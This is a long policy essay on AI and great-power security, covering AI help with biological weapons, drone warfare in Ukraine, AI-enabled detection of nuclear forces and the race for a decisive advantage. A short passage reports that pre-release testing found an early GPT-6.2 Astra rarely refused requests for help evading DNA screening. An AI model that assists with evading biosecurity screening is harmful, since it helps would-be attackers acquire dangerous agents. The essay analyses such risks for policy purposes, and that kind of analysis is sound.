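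OpenAI rates its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, as "High" in biological and chemical capability and "Critical" in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The company had already treated models as "High" in biology in 2025. SecureBio's independent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found both gains and losses compared with earlier models, but no distinct jump in biological capability.

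Some newer tests measure kinds of help that matter mostly to experts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments, and a Sequitur Research test of how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. Better predictions could save a scientist many failed attempts at developing either a vaccine or a weapon.

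Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI lowers the barriers of expertise but that its effect on the overall risk remains substantially uncertain. They don't claim in their chapter on biological risks that AI favors attack over defense. They explain that law and secrecy limit what researchers can test, and that much of the information about governments' use of AI is classified. The main trials since then support both judgments. AI gives large and growing help with knowledge and planning, but nobody has yet shown that it lets novices finish the laboratory work much more often.

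### What AI can do for defenders

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants the United States to use AI to spot outbreaks, diagnose disease, develop drugs and vaccines, and trace an attack to its source. Some of the underlying abilities are improving quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that proteins designed with general-purpose models showed evidence of binding to five chosen targets in laboratory tests. Many drugs and all antibodies work by binding to a target.

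A promising molecule still has to pass safety trials, and factories have to produce enough of it for whole populations. AI can't shorten these steps as much as it shortens design. Attackers face slow physical work too, but they don't need to prove that their product is safe or make billions of doses. AI progress therefore probably won't give defense the advantage unless governments also pay for monitoring, factories and cleaner indoor air before an outbreak.

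### A state's weapon and a small group's weapon

A government that considers a contagious weapon has to fear retaliation, and the disease could spread back to its own people. The weapon is also poorly suited to conquest, since it would neither destroy an enemy's missiles quickly nor stop at a border. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 report in which RAND analysts compared six types of attacker, from a person with few resources to a state almost as advanced as the United States. The analysts found that state programs are hard to block but easier to deter, while some ideological groups are hard to deter but easier to disrupt.

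| | State program | Small group with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| **Main restraint** | Fear of retaliation and blowback | Lack of materials, skill and time to work unnoticed |
| **What AI adds** | Faster work by people who are already experts | Some of the expertise the group lacks |
| **Effect on rival governments** | Suspicion, and pressure to match each other's research | A shared interest in keeping the capability from spreading |
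| **Most useful response** | Tracing attacks and threatening retaliation | Controls on materials, models and published weights |

Retaliation works only if the victim can identify the attacker, and an engineered outbreak may look natural or accidental at first. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that threatening punishment and blocking attackers are both increasingly insufficient as more people gain access to dangerous capabilities. It argues that countries should be able to withstand an outbreak, which would also reduce what a hostile government could gain from causing one.

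Blowback restrains a government less if it thinks it can protect its own people. If AI let one country develop and distribute a vaccine in weeks, a rival might worry that that country could release a disease and survive it, even if the vaccine program was purely defensive. Vaccinating hundreds of millions of people in secret would be extremely difficult, but the fear could still push the rival to speed up its own research. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, has no inspection system that could settle such doubts.

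The American and Chinese governments' interests are much closer when the attacker is a small group, because neither government gains anything from the attack. A lead in AI can't keep a pandemic out of either country if a group abroad starts it with the other country's model. The leader might have better tools for developing vaccines, so leading still has some value.

Shared danger doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises in which 119 participants, including senior officials, faced a scenario where an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Several governments and private groups then race to acquire similar weapons. The organizers wrote the race into the scenario, so it isn't evidence of what real governments would do. But such a disaster could plausibly make others want the weapon, as well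 as discredit it.

### How shared harm changes the payoffs

In the earlier example where attack can disarm a rival, both governments race regardless of what they expect the other to do. Suppose that further AI development by either country also exposes both to 5 units of expected harm from biological attacks by small groups. This number, like the earlier ones, is invented.

| Situation | Lone racer | Lone pauser | Both race | Best choice |
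|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No biological harm** | +4 | −8 | −3 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| **Shared biological harm of 5** | −1 | −13 | −8 | Pause if the rival is at least five-sixths likely to pause |
| **Narrow measures reduce the harm to 1** | +3 | −9 | −4 | Race, whatever the rival does |

Because the harm is shared, a government now loses by racing alone, so it is no longer tempted to exploit a rival's pause. But it still has no reason to pause alone, since its people would face the same biological danger from the rival's models. Each side therefore needs to be very confident that the other will pause. Less confidence would be enough if a second racer added to the danger. If the harm were 10 instead of 5 when both raced, a government whose rival raced would lose 13 whether it paused or not.

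The last row shows why biological risk may not lead to a pause even if both governments take it seriously. Measures that prevent most of the biological harm also remove that reason to pause. In this example, both governments would still prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but only because of the other dangers of racing.

### Three narrower measures

Most companies that make DNA to order check each order against a list of known dangerous sequences before shipping it. According to ScholarPeer, researchers showed that protein-design software could produce variants that the screening tools did not reliably catch, and then helped close the gap. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, warns that fixed lists won't be enough once novel organisms are fairly easy to design. Screening also works poorly if an attacker can order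 from a country that doesn't require it, so the United States and China would each benefit if the other enforced it.

Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, add separate filters that block them, and reserve sensitive abilities for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists such trust-based access among the safeguards for a life-science model. Outside testing also helps. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the separate filters and found that the model rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. But Gounder notes that no American law requires companies to block such requests the way Anthropic did in its five cases.

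Limits on open weights would be the hardest to agree on. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialized biology tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Because China has a stake in open-source AI, a ban on publishing the most dangerous models would hurt it more than screening would. The two governments might find it easier to agree on common tests that a model must pass before its developer publishes the weights.

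Without a common standard, each developer may compare its model only with those already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a trial the American company ran before releasing its Beam model, to test whether Beam gave novices more help with planning a biological weapon than Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small to be statistically significant. The comparison makes sense for one company, since withholding Beam would do little if Kimi K3 were just as dangerous. But if every developer reasons this way, small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

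Like limits on access to hacking tools, all three measures are easier for governments to accept than a pause. They wouldn't stop a state's own weapons program, because a government can make its own DNA and use models without safeguards. The measures work best in combination. The RAND analysts recommend nine overlapping defenses, several of which would be weaker if the United States acted alone.

### When biological risk would justify a broader halt

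The case for a halt would be strong if general progress in AI also produced dangerous biological skills and developers could not reliably contain them. OpenAI's protein experiments give some reason for concern, because its general-purpose models did work that usually requires specialized biology models. Removing biological data from training may therefore become less effective as models get better at reasoning. Theft of model weights is another risk, because safeguards that run on a company's own servers don't protect a stolen copy.

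A pause would also help only if new models added much more danger than existing ones. If current open models already gave attackers most of the help they needed, stopping development would come too late, and spending on vaccines and detection would do more good. There may still be time to act. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes Steph Guerra, who led the RAND study, as saying in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

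A halt would also have to hold back attackers more than defenders, who use the same models to design drugs and analyze outbreaks. It might if the missing defenses were mostly physical, such as factories and monitoring systems, because governments could keep building those with existing AI. But the RAND analysts estimate that the hardest of their defenses need more than four years to build, so a halt of a few months would achieve little. The halt would also have to cover specialized biology tools, many of which are much smaller than the leading general models. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building layered defenses before AI-enabled weapons are demonstrably effective, which governments can start doing without a halt.

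On present evidence, narrow measures are easier to justify than a general pause. A large laboratory trial with current models could change that, especially if novices with AI finished the work far more often than novices without it. A serious attempt at attack that got past both model safeguards and DNA screening could change it too.

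## Autonomous weapons, intelligence collection and nuclear forces

A pandemic started by terrorists would hurt both great powers, but on the battlefield one army's gain is usually the other's loss. A government that holds back its military AI has to consider what a less cautious rival could take from it, which depends partly on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

### Cheap drones and the trouble with massing for an attack

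An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Most of the drones used in Ukraine are not autonomous, because pilots steer them remotely. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that these drones don't really cooperate with one another. He expects a shift toward swarms over the next several decades. Drones in a swarm would share information, attack from several directions at once and adapt to the enemy without waiting for orders.

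Cheap drones help an attacker mainly through numbers. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* treats quantity against quality as one of the contests that AI could change. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes one of its scenarios, in which 950 simple drones defeat better and more expensive ones. The reasoning goes back to a law that the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. If every machine can fire at any enemy machine, the strength of a force is

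effectiveness of each machine × (number of machines)²

Suppose 100 advanced drones meet 300 cheap ones that are each a quarter as effective. The advanced force has a strength of 10,000 and the cheap force 22,500. The cheap drones win, with about 224 left.

Under the law, the side with more machines at the point of contact has the advantage. That side is often the attacker, who chooses where to fight while the defender has to cover the whole front. Faster targeting can also help the attacker if AI finds the defender's guns and command posts before they move. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran as evidence that AI now has a key role in combat, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

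But an attacker must first gather its forces, and drones overhead make that very dangerous. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones challenge the traditional principle of concentrating forces for an attack. Scharre says soldiers in Ukraine report that they cannot mass for an assault because the other side sees them and prepares.

Fearon also guesses that AI would favor defense on the ground. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers have to cross open ground to take territory, and AI makes them easier to see and hit there. But an army that masters a new weapon before its enemy does can still win by attacking. Fearon mentions Azerbaijan, which used drones early and well to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

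### What the war in Ukraine shows

Myre (2026) reports in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* that in October 2026 the front in Ukraine was more than 700 miles long and had barely moved in four years. Most casualties occurred in the "kill zone", a band along the front where drones attacked anything that moved. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, put the zone's edge 15 to 25 kilometers from the front line in *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). Neither army could mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometers of the line. Infantry had to walk the last 10 to 15 kilometers to their positions because vehicles could hardly move, according to *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

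Russian forces adapted by infiltrating in groups of one to three soldiers, who hid along the way and gathered behind Ukrainian positions. This tactic gained ground slowly, and Russia took 22 months to capture the city of Pokrovsk. Russian advances averaged 13.2 square kilometers a day in 2025, or about 0.8% of Ukraine's territory over the year. In the first four months of 2026, the rate fell to 2.9 square kilometers a day, not counting areas that infiltrators had entered but did not control.

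Attackers also suffered more casualties for each square kilometer gained. Euromaidan Press' *What Ukraine's fifth year of war will really look like* puts Russian losses at 76 casualties per square kilometer in December 2025 and 87 in January 2026. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that Russian forces seized or consolidated nearly 197 square kilometers in November 2026. Ukraine's General Staff estimated that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded that month, or roughly 350 per square kilometer. The comparison is rough because the November casualty figure comes from one of the combatants and covers losses along the whole front, and because the two articles measure territory differently.

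Observers disagree about who gained ground that month. ISW gave Russia a net gain of just under 20 square kilometers after subtracting what Ukraine recovered. Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reports instead that Ukraine won back 88 square kilometers. On either count, the front line hardly moved despite an enormous amount of fighting.

The defense depends on seeing the attacker. On November 13, Russia attacked under fog toward Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting 437 Russian soldiers that day, down from 688 the day before, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. One foggy day is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the view that surveillance does more than explosives to stop an advance.

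Fearon treated long, indecisive fighting in earlier wars as a sign that defense had the advantage, and by that test defense clearly has the advantage in Ukraine. ISW nevertheless thinks drones could bring back mobile attack. In its account, Ukraine first destroyed Russian radars and air defenses, then sent longer-range drones against trucks and trains far behind the front. ISW's count of confirmed medium-range strikes rose from 41 in January to 115 in March, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones shift war's course* (2026). Ukrainian troops briefly controlled the sky over one sector, which allowed them to send in armored vehicles, and in March some got 19 kilometers behind positions that Russia had held. ISW thought this had been impossible a year earlier.

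The military experts in Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) are more skeptical and warn against mistaking a tactical advantage in drones for a strategic breakthrough. Events have supported them so far. Ukraine had not broken through by November, even though ISW judged by then that Russia had lost the initiative across the front as a whole, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) reports.

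One army's lead can also easily look like a change in the balance between attack and defense. The military analyst Michael Kofman describes 2025 as a tug of war over the kill zone, according to Hvylya's *15 soldiers per kilometer*. Ukraine began the year with big advantages in drones, but Russia caught up in skill and numbers. Some of Ukraine's gains in 2026 may reflect another such swing, helped by Russia's loss of access to the Starlink satellite network.

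It is uncertain how long any of these patterns will last. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the changes in Ukraine amount to a revolution in military affairs, or a structural shift in how wars work. Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, compares drone swarms to blitzkrieg but doubts that aerial drones will stay decisive, because countermeasures are improving quickly. Ukraine is also using ground robots more, including for supply runs and evacuations that would otherwise expose soldiers to drones. These robots completed over 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*).

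The war is therefore good evidence that large numbers of drones on both sides make it hard to advance on land. It is weaker evidence about autonomous swarms, which neither army has used at scale. If an attacker could replace its losses faster than the defender could, its swarm might cross the kill zone without hiding.

Cheap drones have also helped the weaker side at sea. Scharre notes that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and effectively neutralized Russia's Black Sea fleet, sinking or damaging warships worth hundreds of millions. That made large ships a worse investment for any navy within reach of such boats, whether it planned to attack or defend.

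If AI strengthens defense on land, a government takes less risk by holding back, because a rival with somewhat better drones would still struggle to take its territory. This should make a pause easier to accept, but also less urgent. Countries that face a larger neighbor may also refuse any limit on the weapons that protect them. Ukraine, for example, would have little reason to stop improving its drones while Russia has more soldiers. On balance, land warfare gives governments more reason to continue than to pause.

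### Machine speed and the advantage of going first

A drone-based defense needs sensors, radio links and stocks of working drones. An enemy that destroys enough of these in the first minutes may never face the defense at full strength. Suppose two equal forces have 100 drones each, and one destroys half of the other's in a surprise attack before they can respond. By Lanchester's square law, the attacker then destroys the other 50 and has about 87 left. Each side therefore has a strong reason to fire first, even though both might be safe once their drones were in the air.

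Ukraine showed how such a surprise might work when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields from close by. Fearon sees a similar problem in the western Pacific, where Chinese missiles already threaten American bases and AI could improve the missiles' aim in the opening stage of an attack on Taiwan. He proposes making conventional forces harder to find by relying more on submarines, mobile launchers and dispersed bombers.

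Speed adds another danger, because people may have no time to check what the machines are doing. Warships have had automatic air defenses since at least the 1980s because some missiles arrive too fast for a person to respond. Automatic defenses make mistakes even in this narrow role, and American Patriot batteries were involved in several friendly fire incidents in 2003. Scharre fears that machine control could spread to whole fronts, where swarms on both sides react to each other in seconds. He calls the worst outcome a "flash war", after the flash crashes that trading programs have caused in financial markets. No authority can suspend a war the way stock exchanges suspend trading when prices move too wildly.

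Scharre says that senior American officers strongly prefer to keep a person involved in decisions, partly because they have seen AI make mistakes. But if an enemy's machines make decisions much faster, even if those decisions are worse, an army may feel that it has to give up some human control to match their speed.

Better AI could also make leaders more cautious. Fearon points out that if each side suspects hackers have got into its systems, neither can be confident that a complicated attack will work. He calls this a mild force for peace, if both sides are about equally exposed. But Scharre notes that governments can count aircraft and tanks but can't easily compare two swarming algorithms, so two governments might both expect to win and learn which is stronger only by fighting.

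A pause on more capable AI would do little to reduce this danger, because existing systems are already faster than people. Rivals have a stronger common interest in rules about what a machine may do without human approval than in a pause. Scharre considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic.

### How better sensing could expose nuclear forces

Intelligence collection supports both attack and defense. Satellite photographs of tanks near a border give the threatened country warning of an attack and targets to strike. Before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence agencies detected the preparations and shared what they knew with European allies. This made surprise much harder to achieve, though it did not stop the invasion.

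Whether intelligence collection makes war less likely depends largely on what it finds. Spotting an army that is about to attack helps keep the peace, but finding the weapons a country keeps for retaliation can make war more likely, because those weapons deter only as long as an enemy can't destroy them first. Nuclear powers hide them in submarines and on trucks that move around.

An attacker that wanted to destroy a submarine force would have to do several things in order:

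1. Detect a faint trace. A metal hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field. Better magnetic sensors might notice this from farther away than today's can.
2. Separate the trace from noise. Waves, rocks and other ships also produce signals, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data.
3. Combine several kinds of evidence. A magnetic reading and a sound may each be too weak to trust, but more convincing together.
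4. Keep track of every submarine, across a whole ocean and for as long as the threat lasts.
5. Destroy them all at nearly the same time, before any captain can launch.

Searching for mobile missiles on land would involve much the same steps, using satellite images and radio signals instead of magnetic traces. AI might also learn where crews tend to go. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security advisor, warns of enemies "finding us because we have patterns in the way we do operations". Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) quote her in *AI and International Security*, a study by OpenAI staff based partly on interviews with senior security officials.

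A small improvement in finding targets may not matter much until the attacker can find nearly all of them. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and each attempt to destroy one succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Submarines that survive, on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
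| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker that raises its chance of finding each of ten submarines from 50% to 80% is still very likely to face retaliation. Going from 90% to 99% is a much smaller step, but it raises the chance of escaping retaliation from about a third to nine in ten. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they would not be in reality. If all ten submarines shared a design flaw that gave them away, an attacker might find all of them, or none if it was wrong about the flaw.

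Missile defense would make this worse. If interceptors stop 90% of the missiles they face, an attack by 100 missiles gets ten through on average. If a first strike has already destroyed 90 of the 100, only one gets through on average. A defense that is inadequate against a full arsenal may therefore look adequate against the missiles that survive a first strike, so a rival may see even a purely protective system as part of a plan to attack.

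### Would retaliation survive?

Fearon doubts that even AI far more capable than people could end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To do so, AI would have to make possible either a successful disarming strike or a nearly perfect defense. He thinks both are very unlikely against a country that takes sensible precautions.

His main argument is that nobody could rehearse the attack. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work the first time, against targets the enemy is trying to hide. Even if a computer calculated a high chance of success, leaders could not check the estimate before risking their cities on it. Air traffic control is also complicated, but engineers can improve it by watching it run every day.

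The defender also has many cheap ways to make the search harder. If it adds 900 convincing decoys to 100 real mobile launchers, an attacker that can't tell them apart has to hit all 1,000. Crews can choose their routes by tossing a coin, which no amount of intelligence can predict. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of an enemy's submarine hunters. Fearon also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining so many streams of uncertain data may be beyond any computer.

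AI can help hide things as well as find them. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) describes "fog of war machines", programs that plan deception automatically. They could mix false signals into a military's real radio traffic, so that an enemy never gets clean examples for learning to tell the two apart.

A perfect missile shield would not end the danger either, because nuclear weapons can be delivered in other ways. Fearon mentions Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, which Russia developed at least partly out of concern about American missile defenses. A desperate government might even smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's cities in advance. Fearon expects militaries to guard against hacking by isolating their nuclear command systems more strictly from outside networks. Even a successful hack would disable communications only temporarily, so the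 attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

The opposing case is that these countermeasures might fail against an AI whose abilities nobody can foresee. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that some writers expect AI to find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, or to build a missile defense that stops every missile. In reply to Fearon, the paper argues that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. That is true, but it doesn't make a disarming strike likely. It is a reason for less confidence in any forecast, including one that the first country to build such an AI could safely attack.

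Pruet and colleagues raise a more specific problem of timing. They suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster, so that the decade to 2040 brings a century of advances at today's pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. In this scenario, before the last of them first went on patrol, submarine detection would be 50 years past the level that planners could expect at the end of that submarine's service life.

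Pruet and colleagues offer the example as a hypothetical and do not predict that sensing will speed up this much. They report that AI shows promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. As of February 2026, no such breakthrough had been confirmed. Even after a breakthrough, the attacker would have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean.

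Pruet and colleagues also describe thresholds at which a steady gain in capability suddenly changes what a country can do. In one example, a move looks attractive but leads to disaster seven decisions later. A military whose AI can reliably plan only five or six decisions ahead falls into the trap. With an AI that can plan seven ahead, it avoids the trap and can set similar ones for a rival still limited to six. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a small lead could matter very little until one side crosses a threshold, and then matter a great deal.

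Both sides of this debate can be right about different periods. Fearon's countermeasures seem likely to work if a country has time to adopt them. Some, such as decoys and random routes, are fairly quick, but new submarines take decades. The danger is greatest if sensing improves abruptly and in secret, because the defender would then learn of the problem too late. A country with few weapons, all of one kind, is also in more danger than one that keeps them in submarines, on trucks and on aircraft, because an attacker would need several breakthroughs at once to find all three.

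### When leaders think they are losing their deterrent

As in 1914, governments will act on what they believe, even if they are wrong. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that a group of experts at RAND warned that better analysis of intelligence could convince countries that their weapons were vulnerable and push them into drastic steps. A government can't find out whether its submarines are vulnerable by asking its rival, because a rival that could find them would hide the fact, and one that couldn't might still want the government to fear that it could.

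The mildest response to the threat of a first strike is to build more weapons. To have ten missiles left on average, a country needs 100 if it expects a first strike to destroy 90% of them, and 1,000 if it expects to lose 99%. Its rival may see the buildup as preparation for an attack.

A state could also disperse its nuclear forces, sending submarines to sea and launchers out of their bases. Dispersal protects them, but in a crisis it looks much like preparing for war. Weapons on the move are harder to guard, and local commanders may need more authority to use them if headquarters could lose contact.

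A more dangerous response is to automate the decision to launch, so that an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing a state's leaders. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling further behind.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had fired five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more, and he didn't pass on the alarm. Scharre doubts that an AI would have the right experience to make that judgment, because nobody has data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like. In the same decade the Soviets ran VRYAN, a system that estimated the likelihood of an American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. Intelligence officers got credit for sending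 reports, so they sent worthless ones, and the system ran on bad data.

Finally, a government might strike first because it fears its rival will. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it would lose 10 if its rival attacked first, 8 if it attacked first itself, and nothing if neither attacked. Striking first makes sense only if it thinks the rival is more than 80% likely to attack. If better sensors let it destroy most of the rival's missiles in a first strike, cutting its loss from 8 to 3, the threshold falls to 30%. The rival knows this, so it has more reason to fear an attack and to consider launching one itself.

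Fearon thinks a planned attack with no preceding crisis is unlikely, because few leaders would accept the risk for any gain they could expect. He worries more about a crisis or the early days of a war, when each side already fears the other. He recommends making nuclear forces harder to destroy.

Pruet and colleagues add that a country is less likely to act rashly if it believes it has time to respond to a new threat. A pause could provide that time. The threat to nuclear forces is therefore one of the better military reasons for limiting AI, because both governments could suffer a loss that no victory would make up for. But a government that expects its own sensors to improve first may prefer to continue, and one that trusts its countermeasures may see no need to stop. A frightened government could also respond in ways other than pausing, such as attacking its rival's AI projects. Even a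 narrow ban on submarine-tracking systems would be hard to enforce, since a general model might help scientists design the sensors.

### How better spying can support restraint

A government can also use the tools that might expose a submarine to learn what its rival's AI projects are doing. Leaders who know little about a rival tend to assume the worst. If spies and satellites show that the rival is not training an unusually large model, the government has less reason to rush. The same information would help it watch for cheating under a treaty.

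Spying can also make a lead in AI short-lived, which reduces the gain from racing ahead. In the earlier example where attack can disarm a rival, a lone racer gained 4, a lone pauser lost 8, and each lost 3 if both raced. Suppose the pausing government can steal or copy the leader's model within months, so that the racer gains only 1 and the pauser loses only 2. A government that expects its rival to race should now pause, because losing 2 is better than losing 3. If it expects its rival to pause, it should still race to gain 1. This change turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of Chicken, and mutual restraint would be stable only if the gain from racing alone disappeared.

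A rival may discover a secret independently instead of stealing it. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before outside researchers independently invented and published it. Pruet and colleagues distinguish technological secrets like this from social ones, such as what ministers said about a war plan. A sufficiently capable AI could work out a technological secret from first principles. It might even guess social secrets by predicting how people behave.

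According to the same study, however, important discoveries might soon take place inside a small data center, where an outsider would see nothing unusual. New secrets could then become harder to detect even as old ones become harder to keep, so a government might know its rival's submarine designs but not what the rival's AI had discovered last week.

Model theft can also discourage restraint. A country that keeps its models secure may think it can hold its lead, while one whose models keep getting stolen may try to stay ahead by moving faster. Governments are unlikely to give up better intelligence tools, because they need them to see whether a rival has paused. Intelligence collection strengthens the case for a limit when it shows both governments that neither is about to pull ahead, but weakens it when it brings either side closer to finding the other's nuclear weapons.

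### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The principle rules out one use of AI, but neither country slowed its AI development. A leader gains little from letting AI decide to start a nuclear war, so each government has a reason to follow the principle even if it doubts the other will.

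The principle covers the decision to launch, but an AI could still sort the warning data and alert leaders to incoming missiles. A person with five minutes to accept or reject such a warning has only limited control. AsiaOne reports that Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs of both countries integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell from outside whether software advised a commander or replaced one.

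Experts from the two countries have suggested further steps in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for different practices. He would also ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or vital infrastructure. Neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals by mid-September 2026, before the presidents discussed AI again that November.

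Jiang also proposes a military hotline for incidents involving AI. If one country's defensive program responded to suspicious activity in a way the other mistook for an attack, officials could call to explain what happened. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would answer. Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and she says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over long before then.

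Human control is also easier to promise when nuclear forces are likely to survive an attack. A president who is confident that enough submarines would survive can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, but one who expects to lose them within minutes will feel pressure to hand the decision to a machine. If AI makes those submarines easier to find, it could weaken the one limit on military AI that both countries have accepted.

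## Fear of a decisive advantage, and sabotage as a restraint

A country that could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used any would have most of what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as the ability to get one's way by every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Some writers expect the advantage to go to the first country that develops superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

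Under mutual vulnerability, both sides have a reason to hold back because each can do the other unacceptable harm. But if attack becomes so strong that the winner of the race can escape retaliation, both have a reason to race, and the losing side has a reason to strike before the race is over.

### What a decisive advantage would require

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it met two conditions. It would have to increase military power in a sudden leap, because a gradual gain would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. It would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

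The second condition is harder to meet. The leader has to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it can tolerate, though it doesn't have to rule out retaliation completely. In the earlier example of ten submarines, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one still has about a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one. If a single submarine can destroy ten cities, the attacker's expected loss is about one city, which few leaders would tolerate.

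In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. Delaney writes that a country with a decisive advantage would almost certainly win, but might still suffer heavy losses. Only an overwhelming advantage would let it win with few losses. However, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that any known changes to today's nuclear forces would protect them against weaknesses that AI discovers.

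A lead could also matter a great deal without ending nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "subnuclear dominance" and give the example of a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. They reserve "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that also makes the rival's nuclear weapons ineffective. A government that feared only subnuclear dominance would still have its nuclear deterrent and would have much less reason to risk a war.

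A technical lead also does not turn into power by itself. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that a country would first have to apply its AI to particular tasks at a competitive cost, and that this might sometimes be unworkable.

### The case for racing, and why it may defeat itself

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing. He argued that AI systems will take over AI research and each generation will speed up work on the next, so a small lead will grow into a large one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against nuclear deterrents. He concluded that the democracies have to gain this advantage first, because it would be intolerable for a rival to have it. Later in 2024, a commission that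 advises the US Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

To explain "mere months", Hendrycks and his coauthors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a six-month lead would be worth five years at the old pace. The argument fails if progress slows before the lead has grown that large, or if the follower can copy the leader's system.

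*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models why such a race might be harder to restrain than a nuclear standoff. Suppose that a nuclear first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth V, that a failed strike brings a disaster costing D, and that any strike costs I. Striking is then worthwhile only if

V > [I + (1 − π) × D] / π

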